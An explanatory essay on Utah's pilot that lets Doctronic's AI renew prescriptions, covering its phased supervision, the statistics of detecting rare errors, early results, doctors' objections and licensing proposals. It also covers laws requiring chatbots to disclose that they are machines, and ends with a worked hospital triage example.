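Some states have forbidden particular uses of AI. Illinois, for example, banned AI therapy in 2025, though licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. Utah instead created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy under a 2024 law. The office can agree with a regulator to waive a state rule for one company for a limited time. In January 2026 the start-up Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions under such an agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* calls this the first known effort in the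 country to rely on AI alone for renewals.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes each step of a prescription renewal. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if they conflict, it passes the case to a doctor.

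The system may renew prescriptions for only about 190 listed medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. Patients must also see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals.

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases, rather than an exam, as evidence of its AI's ability. The AI chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. The study is closer to practice than a multiple-choice test, but Doctronic's two founders co-wrote it, and treating a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

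Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against this one activity, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement, but it did not give the software a licence. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason, and every prescription goes out under a licensed doctor's name. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state had nevertheless crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license", whatever people call it. He is right that the software now does something the law had reserved for licensed people. But Doctronic's permission covers only one task, and the state can withdraw it more easily than a doctor's licence, which covers thousands.

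### How the pilot reduces supervision

Doctronic was to earn its independence in three phases, a little like a newly qualified doctor:

| Phase | What doctors review | Length in the original agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients |
| Two | Every renewal, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | A monthly sample of 5–10% | From then on |

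Utah later tightened the first phase. Each group of medicines now has to reach 250 reviewed prescriptions separately. This is an improvement because 250 renewals mostly for blood pressure pills would reveal little about how the system handles antidepressants. The office must also approve the move to phase two, and it has removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

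Doctronic needs the state's approval to advance, unlike an AI developer that decides for itself whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. The agreement's benchmarks include how often doctors agree with the AI and how often the AI approves a request, but the agreement gives no required figures. The office's general rule requires a clinical AI tool to reach a numeric agreement rate before supervision eases. Without that number, outsiders can't tell what result would keep the system from advancing.

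A review of 250 cases can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If a system has a serious error rate of p, the chance that it makes no serious errors in 250 independent cases is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. A perfect record in phase one would therefore still be compatible with

0.012 × 10,000 = 120

serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. A perfect record over the first two phases of the original plan, or 1,250 patients, would bring that down to about 24.

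In phase three, doctors may take a long time to find rare errors. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals and doctors review 5% of renewals, they would see one such mistake in every 20,000 renewals, on average. Doctronic received 2,317 requests in its first nine months. At that rate, it would take more than six years to reach 20,000 renewals, even if the system approved every request. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal the problem sooner, which is one reason the agreement requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists which renewals came from an AI.

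### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought this was right 69% of the time and too cautious 31% of the time. Overall, the doctor and the AI agreed in

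(0.72 × 0.91) + (0.28 × 0.69) ≈ 85%

of cases. The disagreements are not equally serious. In about 9% of all cases the AI was needlessly cautious, which costs a doctor some time. In about 6% it would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted to know more first.

The rate at which doctors agree with an AI means little without a human baseline, because doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. That is encouraging, but the early reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They also relied on information the AI had gathered. If the software never asked about a patient's dizziness, the reviewer wouldn't know about it either, and the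 two would agree.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes later data, which journalists obtained in October. The AI had completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September, or about a quarter. This seems far below the 72% in the earlier results, but the two figures may count different things. For example, some requests may have ended before any medical questions because the software couldn't verify the prescription. Doctronic says its system agrees with doctors 97% of the time, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its data for the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and the case raised a safety concern.

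About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had planned to measure most of them later. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The evidence so far supports continuing the trial under supervision. It doesn't show that the system is as safe as a doctor, let alone "infinitely safer", as one of Doctronic's founders described it to Politico.

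### What doctors object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learnt of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. They argued that each refill requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, so it isn't a clerical task. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for years. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that several members described the pilot at an earlier meeting as practising medicine without a licence. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

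The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that doctors were still approving every renewal. The doctors' approval was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't address the board's worry about the later phases, when doctors will no longer approve every renewal.

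Supporters of the pilot think its critics compare the AI with an ideal appointment. Doctronic says in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. If the alternative is a rushed renewal, or no medicine at all, a few minutes of consistent questions from the AI may be better. To find out, the state would need to measure how often doctors make mistakes in ordinary renewals, as well as how often they disagree with the AI.

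The most specific objection is that the system may lack the medical information it needs. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require regular blood tests. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. The AI asks patients whether they have had their tests, but they may not know the results. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to health records, and the state's slides later listed better record access among the improvements to the pilot.

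Critics also ask who would be responsible for a harmful renewal. The same researchers reported that Doctronic's terms capped damages and sent disputes to private arbitration. The state says that patients keep their right to sue, that companies must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure, and that its agreements forbid broad disclaimers of liability. These protections matter more than whose name is on the prescription, because a doctor whose name is on thousands of automated renewals can't have thought about each one.

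The FDA's role is unsettled too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts think it falls under the FDA's oversight. The company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission. Becker's reports that the FDA declined to comment in January and said the matter fell outside its authority.

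Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned that letting AI handle refills could lead to letting it diagnose. Utah moved in that direction within months. In October it let Nolla Health's app assess acne from a face scan and prescribe one of eight creams or gels, with no earlier prescription from a doctor. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another new pilot, in which software assigns diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and drafts exercise plans for them.

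Gradually expanding what an AI system may do is less worrying if each step needs new evidence. The acne pilot again starts with full review, for its first 100 patients, and a doctor chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the board before the state approved the pilot. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. The board didn't get the suspension it asked for, but its protest seems to have changed how Utah approves such projects.

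### Licensing software like a doctor

Bressman and others think AI that does a doctor's work should go through something like a doctor's training. Utah's slides to the medical board list a version of this as one of four possible long-term models. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then enforce standards for as long as the system was in use. An exam would come at the start, as it does for people, and the system would have to renew its licence periodically.

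The residency is the most valuable part of this proposal because supervised work could show whether the software has the everyday abilities that an exam leaves out. The exam would be useful mainly for screening out weak systems with little effort. After the residency, the software should be licensed only for the tasks it has practised, since a year of handling prescription refills well is little evidence that it can assess chest pain.

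The comparison with doctors has a bigger problem, which is that a software update changes every copy at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 doctors each renew five prescriptions a day, and that one drug accounts for 2% of renewals. If one doctor comes to believe something false about that drug, the number of patients affected is

5 × 0.02 = 0.1 a day

or one every ten days. If a single AI system handles all 10,000 renewals and an update introduces the same false belief, it affects 200 patients on the first day. The other 1,999 doctors also provide some protection, since a pharmacist will notice that one doctor's prescriptions look odd. When every prescription contains the same mistake, it may look like the new normal.

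Shared software also has the advantage that a correction reaches every copy at once, whereas professions can take years to abandon an outdated treatment. A regulator could also test each new version of a program overnight, provided it had questions the developer hadn't seen, while it would be impractical to retest 2,000 doctors every time they read a journal article.

A licence for software should therefore apply to a particular version. The FDA already lets device manufacturers submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, those changes don't need a new application. A large update could also go to 1% of patients first. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates, but its review phases are defined by number of patients rather than by version, so the version that doctors check in phase one might not be the one that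 works alone in phase three. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has raised a similar concern about vendors who change a tool after it has passed its first review.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Turing test results are relevant to whether an operator should have to disclose that its system is a machine, because a duty to disclose matters most when people can't tell for themselves. The San Diego results suggest that people often can't, even when they are looking for a machine. Turing test results have little bearing on whether a system may prescribe medication.

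Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI by the start of the conversation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems and gave existing text and image generators slightly longer to mark their output, but they didn't postpone the chatbot duty.

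The Act makes an exception where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are talking to an AI. A Turing test could help decide whether a company qualifies. A chatbot that answers every question in bullet points on a page headed "virtual assistant" may be obvious enough. One that uses slang and talks about its personal life is not obvious enough if attentive people mistake it for a human more often than they identify it as an AI. The test would have to use the company's own prompts, since a persona can greatly change the result.

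California's first bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. A prosecutor has to show intent, and the law doesn't cover a bot that merely befriends someone. Under a second law, in force since January 2026, the operator of a companion chatbot must say clearly that it isn't human if a reasonable person would think it was. The operator must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

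Another California law, which took effect in January 2026, bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. A chatbot that did so would be posing both as a person and as someone who had passed the licensing exams. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI before it discusses their prescription.

Daniel Dennett, who in 1985 had defended the Turing test as a quick probe of intelligence, gave the best-known argument for such laws in his 2023 essay *The Problem With Counterfeit People*. Counterfeit money harms more than the person who accepts it, because it makes people doubt good notes too. Dennett thought machines that pass as people would damage trust in the same way. We can hardly help treating a fluent speaker as a person with beliefs and aims, and we rely on this when we make agreements, take advice or argue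 about politics. If anyone we talk to might be a product used to serve someone else's interests, we could be manipulated or stop trusting strangers altogether. He wanted severe penalties for making counterfeit people or passing them on, and built-in marks that would let other devices detect them, as copiers detect banknotes.

Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money is imperfect, because a fake banknote is worthless once exposed, while good advice is still good when people learn it came from a chatbot. That is a reason to require labels rather than ban the machines, and Dennett's objection was to machines passing as people. His argument also doesn't depend on whether machines think, since a machine that understood every word would still deceive people if it posed as a human.

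Swindlers won't label their bots, but a duty to disclose makes it easier to punish them, and it binds the honest companies that run most chatbots. A more serious weakness is that a chatbot can influence people who know it is a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program but still asked him to leave the room while she used it. California's rules on suicide and on breaks for children address this by requiring operators to do more than disclose.

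### A hospital with a 95% score

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that would question patients arriving at the emergency department and decide who needs a doctor immediately and who can wait. The supplier points out that the assistant scored 95% on a medical licensing exam. The numbers in this example are invented.

The tempting calculation is that a system which gets 5% of exam questions wrong will sort 5% of patients wrongly. But patients leave things out when they describe their symptoms, as people who consulted chatbots did in a British experiment, so the real rate might be, say, 15%. Of every 10,000 patients, suppose that 200 need a doctor immediately, and that the assistant is equally likely to misjudge urgent and other patients. The expected errors are then:

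| Per 10,000 patients | 5% error rate | 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients told to wait | 10 | 30 |
| Other patients sent straight to a doctor | 490 | 1,470 |
| All errors | 500 | 1,500 |

The hospital can't tell from the exam score which column it is in or how the errors divide between the first two rows. That division matters because leaving an urgent patient in the waiting room is far worse than seeing a sprained ankle too soon. A system with a 15% error rate would miss none of the 200 if all its errors were on the side of caution, though it might fill the department with people who could have waited.

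The hospital also needs to know how often its nurses miss urgent patients. If they miss 8%, or 16 in every 10,000 arrivals, the assistant would miss fewer than they do at the lower error rate and many more at the higher one. The decision therefore depends on the assistant's actual error rate, which the exam didn't measure.

The hospital could first test the assistant on the records of 200 past emergencies and count how many it misses. This would rule out a very bad system within a day. But a nurse has already written those cases up clearly, so a good result would have some of the same weakness as the exam score.

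The next test should use real patients. The assistant could question people as they arrive, while nurses make every decision without seeing its answers. A doctor would later judge which patients had needed immediate care. The test needs many patients because emergencies are rare. About 20 of 1,000 arrivals would be emergencies, and the assistant would miss an average of one at the lower rate and three at the higher. A system with the higher rate would still miss no more than one about 18% of the time. Over 10,000 arrivals, the expected numbers are 10 and 30, and a system with the higher rate is very unlikely to miss as few as 10.

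If the assistant does well, the hospital should test it together with the nurses, perhaps by using it on randomly chosen days. Nurses may catch most of its mistakes, or they may start to trust it and miss patients they would once have noticed. The hospital should decide by comparing how many urgent patients wait too long on days with and without the assistant, and it should set the acceptable number before it sees the data. If the supplier replaces the underlying model halfway through, the hospital has to start counting again.
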